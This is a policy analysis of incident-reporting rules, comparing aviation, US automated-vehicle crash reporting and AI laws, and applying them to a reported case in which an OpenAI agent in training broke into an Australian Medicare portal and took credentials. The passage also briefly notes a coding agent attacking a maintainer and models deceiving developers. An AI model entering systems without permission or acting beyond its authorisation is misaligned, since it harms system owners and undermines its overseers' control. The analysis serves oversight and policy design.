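Confidentiality is the main incentive to report in this example. The regulator could instead fine companies for hiding incidents, but if reports were published and the chance of discovery were 10 percent, the extra fine would have to exceed $88 million. Inspections or whistleblower protection would also help by raising the chance of discovery. Some real companies would report because they think it is right, but the calculation concerns a company with something to hide, and India's promise of no penalties changes little for that company.

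### What aviation learned

The main precedent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same airport and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

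The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots distrusted it, since the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record the violation. However, it generally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

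People have sent in more than two million reports. This shows that a confidential system can keep its users' trust for decades, but not how many fewer reports a punitive one would have received. Denmark offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its parliament changed the law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than 900 in its first year. Publicity and a simpler procedure must explain some of the increase, but a change of that size is hard to explain without the protection.

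Denmark, however, required controllers to report. It protected those who did and could fine those who did not. American aviation also combines its voluntary system with mandatory notice of accidents, much as companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes. India's proposals would remove the penalty for an incident without adding one for failing to report it.

AI developers may also find it easier than pilots to hide an incident. When two aircraft come too close, the other crew and the controller have a record of it and radar records it too, so a pilot who doesn't report it may well be caught. When an agent breaks into a server, the developer may have the only logs that identify the agent. Developers are also harder to keep anonymous, because only a few companies train frontier models and the details of an incident could reveal which one was involved. A report from one of several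 hundred thousand American pilots is easy to disguise.

The aviation model fits individual engineers better. Like pilots, engineers may see mistakes that management has missed or does not want to discuss, and they mainly fear losing their jobs. If India opens its database to them, keeps their names from employers and protects them from dismissal, it could learn of incidents that companies have chosen to hide.

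## Automated vehicles in the United States: compulsory crash reports in practice

Since 2021, companies that make or run automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government, which publishes most of what they send and can fine them for leaving things out. This requirement is nearly the reverse of India's proposal for penalty-free reporting. It is also one of the few mandatory disclosure rules for an AI technology to have been in force long enough to have a track record.

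The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued Standing General Order 2021-01 on 29 June 2021 under existing vehicle safety law, which already let it order any person to file reports. It amended the order that August, in 2023 and in 2025. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it, currently 106 carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers.

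### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to keep watching the road. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The current rules, from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), are stricter for automated driving:

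| What happened in the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was alone or hit something | No report | 15th of the next month |

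A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the vehicle's driving automation system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The same rule applies to prototypes.

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. If a customer writes on Monday 1 June that her car hit a cyclist while driver assistance was on, the report is due on Saturday 6 June. The company sends what it knows and updates the report if it learns something important, but it doesn't have to look for more information. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

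### What NHTSA receives and publishes

NHTSA removes personal information from the reports and posts them online every month as spreadsheets, with the company's name, the vehicle model and a description of the crash. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as business secrets, which are among those researchers would most like to see: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative.

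NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that companies will file 3,704 first reports a year on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving, plus about 445 updates. Automated driving accounts for roughly 60 percent of the first reports, even though millions of cars have driver assistance and far fewer have automated driving. This is partly because companies must report a crash in which a driverless car scrapes a post, but not the same crash in a car with driver assistance.

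NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, describes several defects. Two companies may report the same crash, and the number that links their reports can be wrong or missing. Some companies have confused automated driving systems with driver-assistance systems. NHTSA also publishes the reports largely as it receives them. One 2026 report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, has the day and street redacted, and its narrative puts Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona.

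### Why raw counts cannot rank companies

The most serious gaps are that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, and that some of them learn about many more of their crashes than others do. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have these records:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 20 million miles | 2 million miles |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 40 | 10 |
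| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Share of crashes the company hears about | 90% | 40% |
| Reports the company files | 36 | 4 |

Alder files nine times as many reports as Birch, but Birch's vehicles crash two and a half times as often per mile. Adding mileage would only partly correct the comparison, because Alder would show 1.8 reported crashes per million miles and Birch 2.0, making them look about equally safe. Comparing them accurately would also require knowing how many crashes are missing from each company's reports.

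Birch resembles a carmaker whose vehicles send it little data. Such a carmaker may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. Tesla's cars transmit data automatically, and in the first figures NHTSA released, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 driver-assistance crashes. Some of that may reflect how Tesla's system performs or how many drivers use it, but the count cannot separate these causes from better detection. The order also discourages better monitoring, because a company that installs it will report more crashes.

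Even an accurate crash rate would not measure how badly automated vehicles drive, because it would include crashes that other drivers caused. The Waymo robotaxi in the Scottsdale report, for example, was waiting at a red light when a speeding SUV hit it from behind.

Several commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage. It refused, saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a scorecard, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. Reporting mileage would burden makers of privately owned cars that transmit little data, but that is a weak objection to requiring it from robotaxi operators, which track every vehicle they run.

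### What Cruise told regulators

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7 miles per hour.

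By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. The timeline below combines NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The DMV licenses driverless cars, and the commission regulates passenger services.

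- 3 October: Cruise gave NHTSA the full video and then filed the written report that was due within one day. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. It also told the commission by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The DMV says the footage Cruise showed it ended at the first stop.
- 11 October: Cruise filed its ten-day update to NHTSA, again without the dragging.
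- 13 October: the DMV received the full video. It had learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the footage.
- 19 October: the commission received the full video, two weeks after requesting information.
- 24 October: the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise said in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.
- 3 November: Cruise corrected its report to NHTSA.

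NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video. According to Cruise's summary of the law firm's findings, staff meant to play the full video in every meeting and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably interfered in three of them. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators. But poor connections do not explain why two written reports omitted the dragging. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

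### The penalties

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation |

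The consent order and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* give the amounts of the penalties from NHTSA and the prosecutors. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise complied with their terms for three years. In California, Cruise first offered to pay $75,000, and the California Public Utilities Commission asked in a ruling why it should not pay $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid the higher amount, and that this was the maximum penalty.

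The three fines total $2,112,500, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, though it cited cost and competition.

NHTSA also made Cruise file extra reports for two years. These covered mileage by postal area, software updates, safety metrics and known traffic violations. A review of Cruise's older reports found four more that lacked necessary details.

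### From reports to investigations and recalls

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide which crashes to investigate. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, an automated-driving developer, after identifying 16 crashes. Avride's vehicles had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, with a safety monitor in the driver's seat in every crash. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents had been falling relative to its mileage, but the public crash data can't be used to check this because they don't include mileage.

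As far as the published account shows, none of the crashes put anyone in hospital, and the worst involved a minor injury. The order therefore helped NHTSA find a fault before it killed someone, even though a crash has to happen before there is anything to report.

The crash-reporting order is less useful for dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions, so the order did not require it to report these events. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

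In 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden. But a company can search its logs for a narrow category such as driving past a stopped school bus, whereas a duty to report every instance of hard braking would produce an enormous number of useless reports. NHTSA had already required Cruise to report traffic violations that led to no citation. The administration may instead address the driving itself. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

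### How the 2025 amendment loosened the duty

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. They now have five days, and update it only if they learn something new. NHTSA also:

- stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only trigger was a tow;
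- dropped most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one;
- let one company report for all those involved, unless they have different information;
- ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds that the order's basic structure survived but that the amendment "significantly eases" some duties. Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order.

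NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the official reasons. The one-day limit forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a notable crash. These are fair reasons for a regulator that investigates after the fact, but they would be weaker for reports of stolen passwords.

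NHTSA expects the changes to cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. At about two hours and $250 each, the reports would cost around $2.4 million a year. A fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the vehicles had become safer, because the reporting criteria also changed.

An order that an agency can issue without the legislature is also easy to weaken or end. NHTSA's crash-reporting order expires in April 2028. Mondaq reported in 2025 that the agency would propose a permanent rule that November, but in May 2026 it was still only planning to propose one.

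### What carries over to general-purpose models

The trigger for reporting is the most useful part for an AI law to copy. NHTSA defined a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, partly so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements. An AI law could use a similarly concrete event, such as an AI agent entering someone else's computer system without permission. A legislature could also copy the rule that an unverified allegation starts the reporting period.

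NHTSA's coverage of prototypes is also a good example for AI rules. Its reporting requirement applies to vehicles on public roads, whether or not they are for sale. An equivalent AI rule would apply whenever a model acts on an outside system, even during training, and would have covered the agent in the Medicare portal.

Counting incidents would be harder for other AI systems. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their strongest category of evidence on harm, but point out that for most AI harms there are no public data on how much people use the systems. There is also no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile driven. A regulator could count conversations, tasks or hours of agent activity, and each measure could rank the same developers differently.

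Recalls would work only for some AI models. Avride could update its whole fleet, and a developer can likewise update a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The biggest difference between car crashes and some AI incidents is that outsiders can more easily find out about a crash. The Cruise crash involved an injured woman and was recorded on video, and several agencies talked to one another about it, so the DMV had the full video within eleven days. NHTSA also checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and complaints from the public. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only when OpenAI told it, 83 days later. If a model deceives its developer during training and never interacts with an outside system, there may be no victim to complain and no evidence outside the company.

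A reporting duty for such incidents would therefore need rules that NHTSA can partly do without, such as a duty to keep and review logs, access for outside auditors, and protection for employees who speak up. Reviewing logs would cost the most. OpenAI's review of its agents reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, five days of review would cost more than a year of crash reports from the entire American industry.

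## The cases compared: rules, legal force and one incident under each regime

The table is current as of early December 2026. For countries with several reporting rules, it lists the one most likely to apply to a frontier developer.

| Regime | Legal status | Whom it covers | What counts as an incident | Recipient | Period for the first report | Independent checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
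| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Providers of models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible infrastructure disruption; infringement of rights | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office can evaluate models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force; reporting notice still a draft | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions | Draft: a risk to life, safety or rights becomes real, or serious harm to public safety | Science ministry (draft) | 24 hours (draft) | None required | 30 million won |
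| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
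| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, in committee | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord and task force demand | Voluntary; the demand names no statute | Six signatories; the demand addresses AI companies generally | Undefined | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Outside auditor | None stated |
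| Australia, planned statute | Announced, no bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Undefined | Government | "Rapidly" | Independent model evaluation | "Significant" |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Companies that cooperate | None | None | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None |
| China, cybersecurity reporting | In force | Network operators | Harm to networks, systems or data above a severity threshold | Cyberspace authorities, sometimes police | 1 to 4 hours | None in the reporting rules | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
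| India, CERT-In directions | In force | Companies and public bodies | About twenty listed events, including unauthorised access | CERT-In | 6 hours | None required | A year in prison, a fine or both |
| US crash reporting | In force until April 2028 | 106 named companies | A crash with driving automation on | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes | None required | About $139 million per related series |

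The shortest deadlines in force come from cybersecurity rules that contain few or no provisions on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act and Australia's planned statute seem the most likely to cover a harmless break-in by an AI agent, but neither has legal force yet. Among the AI statutes in force, only California's sets a fixed reporting period for frontier developers in its text.

### The Medicare incident under each rule

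The deadlines below are calculated as if all these rules had been in force in June 2026 and had applied to OpenAI, and as if the model had used enough computation to be covered, which the public record doesn't establish. The reporting period starts on 12 August, the date by which OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If staff understood what had happened before then, every deadline would have been earlier.

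Nobody was hurt in the break-in, which OpenAI described in an email quoted by Information Age. According to the email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said the model had also retrieved credentials.

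| Rule | Does the event fit? | Report due if it does | Delay if OpenAI reported on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, CERT-In directions | Probably | 12 August | 29 days |
| China, cybersecurity reporting | Probably not | 12 August | 29 days |
| White House task force demand | Probably, but it has no definition | "Immediately" | Up to 29 days |
| South Korea, draft notice | Doubtful | 13 August | 28 days |
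| FRONTIER Act | Probably | 15 August | 26 days |
| New York and Illinois | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU code of practice | Doubtful | 17 August | 24 days |
| EU AI Act without the code | Almost certainly not | No fixed date | Cannot be calculated |
| California | Almost certainly not | 27 August | 14 days |
| Australia, planned statute | Almost certainly | No date yet | Cannot be calculated |
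| US crash reporting | No | None | None |
| United Kingdom | No duty | None | None |

Under the Indian and Chinese rules, the deadline could have extended into the early hours of 13 August, depending on when OpenAI made its record.

### Where the lack of injuries decides the result

The agent did not steal or alter a frontier model's weights, and nothing close to a catastrophe happened, so those two parts of California's definition do not apply. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The remaining part covers models that deceive their own developer to get around the developer's controls. This agent got around the access controls of a government website, and OpenAI's published account describes no deception of the kind the law covers. Even if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI, the company would still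 have had to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

Nobody would have had to report the event in New York or Illinois either, so their 72-hour deadline, though much shorter than California's 15 days, would have made no difference.

The agent caused none of the harms in the EU AI Act's definition. The closest is an infringement of fundamental rights. If the agent had copied thousands of patient records, OpenAI might have had to report it on that ground, but aggregate statistics and program files don't identify anyone. A small test file is not serious damage to property either.

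The EU's code of practice is harder to apply. OpenAI signed the code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The company could argue that the Act's definition takes priority, so that a breach without one of the listed harms is not reportable, or that this breach was not "serious". The second argument seems weak, because the intruder could run commands on a government server and took credentials, but the first might succeed. A cautious signatory would have reported by 17 August.

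South Korea's draft notice requires an incident to be reported only if a risk to life, safety or fundamental rights has become real. Stolen credentials put privacy at risk, but it is hard to say that the risk has become real if nobody uses them to reach personal data. If the ministry took a broader view, the first report would have been due on 13 August, an account of the immediate response on 20 August, and an explanation of the cause on 28 August. All three dates are before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.

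### Where the break-in itself could be enough

India's directions fit the event better than any AI statute in force. They list unauthorised access to a computer system as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. CERT-In has said that the six-hour limit is meant for more serious cases, which leaves a little doubt, but control of a government server probably qualifies. This conclusion assumes that the rule applies to the developer, and would be much less certain otherwise.

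China's rules also define an incident by harm to networks, systems or data, but operators must report only fairly large incidents. One involving a few files from a statistics portal probably wouldn't meet the threshold.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the event probably counts as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI has said that it did not authorise the agent's actions, and for weeks its staff did not know about them. The security team's internal record would be good evidence that by 12 August OpenAI had the reasonable belief that starts the 72-hour reporting period. A report on 10 September would have been 26 days late and could have cost OpenAI up to $26 million, at $1 million a day.

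Even a prompt report under the FRONTIER Act would have gone to the US government, so Services Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI or American officials to tell it.

Australia's planned duty would send the report to the government of the affected country. The Straits Times describes a duty to report AI security breaches, while White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes a duty to report incidents involving developers' systems. The Medicare intrusion fits both descriptions. If the duty had been in force with the 72-hour limit from Australia's critical infrastructure law, the government would have received the report by 15 August. Officials would then have had to pass the report to Services Australia.

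### A model still in training

OpenAI says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". That makes the AI laws harder still to apply, because most of them attach duties to a kind of model. The EU's Act generally exempts development before a model goes on the market, but not real-world testing. OpenAI could say it never intended a real-world test. A regulator could reply that the agent was working on the open internet and acted on a real government server. The regulator's argument makes more sense, but it may not be the stronger one legally.

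In the United States, OpenAI could argue that the agent was not yet a frontier model if its training had not passed 10^26 operations. Australia might avoid this problem by covering companies as a whole. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* says the planned framework would apply to companies that develop and operate frontier models. If the final rules required these companies to report any incident their agents caused, the state of the individual model would not matter.

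India's and China's rules also apply regardless of what sort of software caused an incident, because they describe only what happened to the network. A rule modelled on the American crash order would share this advantage if it applied whenever an agent entered an outside system without permission.

Such a rule could cover too much. Thousands of companies run small agents that collect information from websites, and some of these agents will ignore a site's terms or open a page its owner meant to hide. A legislature could limit the duty to agents that run commands on someone else's server, obtain credentials, or read data behind an access control. It could also limit the duty to frontier developers, though a break-in by a cheap model may do just as much damage.

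### Three gaps shared by California and the EU

The worked example covers a single event, but Gomez and colleagues tested definitions on a wider range of cases and found similar problems. They built a framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI law and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. They applied it to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied the details to see when the result changed. The possible results were escalation, an alert to share information, or no international response.

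The framework handled sudden, severe events well. For example, it flagged for escalation a cyber-espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code. Existing laws handle near misses, related small incidents and irreversible harm less well.

The omission of near misses is the gap that matters most for the Medicare case. If a law requires reporting only after confirmed harm, a developer that cannot see what happens outside its systems can truthfully say it knows of none. Developers see most of the warning signs but have the weakest incentive to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and treat it as an argument for mandatory reporting.

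The framework would probably have produced an alert for the Medicare intrusion. It lists loss of developer control as grounds for immediate escalation, but the closest of the ten test cases received only an alert. In that case, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. An alert would have been proportionate for the Medicare intrusion too, because Australia mainly needed to know about the flaw and the credentials.

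The second gap is in how the laws treat related incidents. Users of the chatbot Grok created non-consensual sexualised images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern at four or five. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, and the EU's Act has no rule for adding incidents together. Under the Commission's draft guidance, patterns would be considered in deciding whether rights were infringed, so the EU's gap is slightly smaller than California's.

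OpenAI's Australian incidents could naturally be counted together. Its agents reached several agencies' websites within a short period, and in at least two cases they tried to get past access controls. But counting the incidents together would not have triggered California's law, because none of them involved an injury. A rule on related incidents needs to be based on something else, such as the number of systems entered or credentials taken. It also needs to define where one incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as an open problem.

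Some harms do not occur as separate incidents that can be counted. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT caused these problems, and it may be that no single conversation looks like an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance, where banks track fraud losses and act when the losses exceed a set limit. For AI, regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm, then require continuous monitoring and set the level at which a company must report.

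The same method might help with near misses. Suppose a developer's agents try to get around access controls in two of every 100,000 tasks. Instead of reporting each attempt, the company could report only if the rate rose above five per 100,000. This would spare the regulator thousands of minor reports and still reveal that a new model behaves worse than the last. But someone has to choose the threshold, and if each developer sets its own, a careless one can set it high enough never to report.

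Irreversible harm is the third gap. The framework covers whether someone can contain the problem, restore control, and repair both the technical damage and the damage to society. In the Medicare case, staff could close the flaw, delete the test file and change the credentials, so almost everything was reversible. But nobody can recover stolen model weights once they have been copied around the world. Yet California does not require a report of stolen weights until someone is injured. The EU's Act mentions irreversibility only to narrow the duty to report disruptions of critical infrastructure.

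Ten cases are too few to measure how often the laws would miss something, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might classify the cases differently. For example, it escalates both the Grok images and the psychological harm, although neither reached level four in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. The framework is also about international responses, so an incident it discards may still deserve a report to a national regulator. The three gaps do not depend on these ratings, however, because they can be found by reading the statutes.

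### What twenty other jurisdictions require

California and the EU at least have reporting duties for AI developers. Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in twenty jurisdictions that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Australia. It excludes the United States and China, where most leading developers are, so the findings do not describe the world as a whole.

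Five researchers collected the texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They read laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills in full rather than summaries or news reports. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The final set has 382 provisions from 101 instruments.

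Only 22 percent of those provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the binding ones, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. The researchers also counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, nine of which are dedicated AI regulators.

Reporting was the subject on which they most often found nothing. They identified 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report serious incidents:

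- 19 state no consequence for failing to report;
- six state a definite period, such as 72 hours;
- three state both a period and a consequence.

Two of the three complete ones are in the EU's AI Act as amended. The third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. It binds the courts that use the technology, not the companies that develop it.

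Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires a provider to report a serious AI incident, but their sample excludes the United States, where California has such a duty. If the Medicare agent had broken into a ministry in Japan, Kenya or Canada, none of the AI rules they mapped there would have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone. Mengesha and colleagues, who include the United States, found that only the EU and California required incident reports specific to AI as of May 2026. They add that no other jurisdiction encouraged voluntary reports, which seems too strong because Korea's financial guidelines do.

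The 22 percent figure measures how much of the written material is binding, not how much protection people get. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a text, so a major duty on every frontier developer can count the same as a minor duty on a court. They also based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which makes it less surprising that the EU covers them best. As a check, they removed twelve instruments that define only generative AI, and the overall pattern remained.

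Soft law can also put more pressure on a company than its legal form suggests. The study classifies the United Arab Emirates central bank's guidance note on AI as soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. An American laboratory training an agent doesn't face this risk because it has no comparable licence.

Countries without a frontier developer have more control over how people use AI, which is an argument for concentrating their rules there. Schwab and colleagues note that most of the rules they found already do this. But a country can regulate every local use of AI and still learn nothing about an agent that enters its systems from abroad. The Medicare incident happened in Australia, which is in Schwab and colleagues' sample, without any Australian buying or using the model.

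### The United Kingdom: guidance and voluntary testing

The United Kingdom has published a great deal about AI but requires very little of model developers. Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British instruments with 44 provisions. Twelve provisions are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The incident provision already in operation is part of a non-binding evaluation template, under which companies are asked to have a procedure for reporting incidents but are not asked to report them.

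The UK government does much of the testing itself. Its AI Security Institute tests what models can do, tries to break their safeguards, and measures "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already achieve. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift tests in only two texts, the institute's own and the EU's code of practice. The institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot make a company change a model.

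This approach has produced useful information. In July 2026, agents attacked real systems during the institute's own tests, and the institute published an account the same month. No AI statute is known to have brought an incident to public attention that quickly. The institute could publish quickly because it had run the tests and held the records, but it would not have had the logs of an internal training run at OpenAI.

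Suppose the agent had entered a National Health Service statistics portal instead of the Medicare one. As in Australia, any duty to report under data protection law would have fallen on the health service, and probably only if the agent had read personal data. OpenAI might well have told the institute, because the two already work together, but none of the AI rules in Schwab and colleagues' map would have required it to.

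In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Two years later, Schwab and colleagues found no AI statute covering the whole economy, and the government does not appear to have introduced a bill to impose those requirements.
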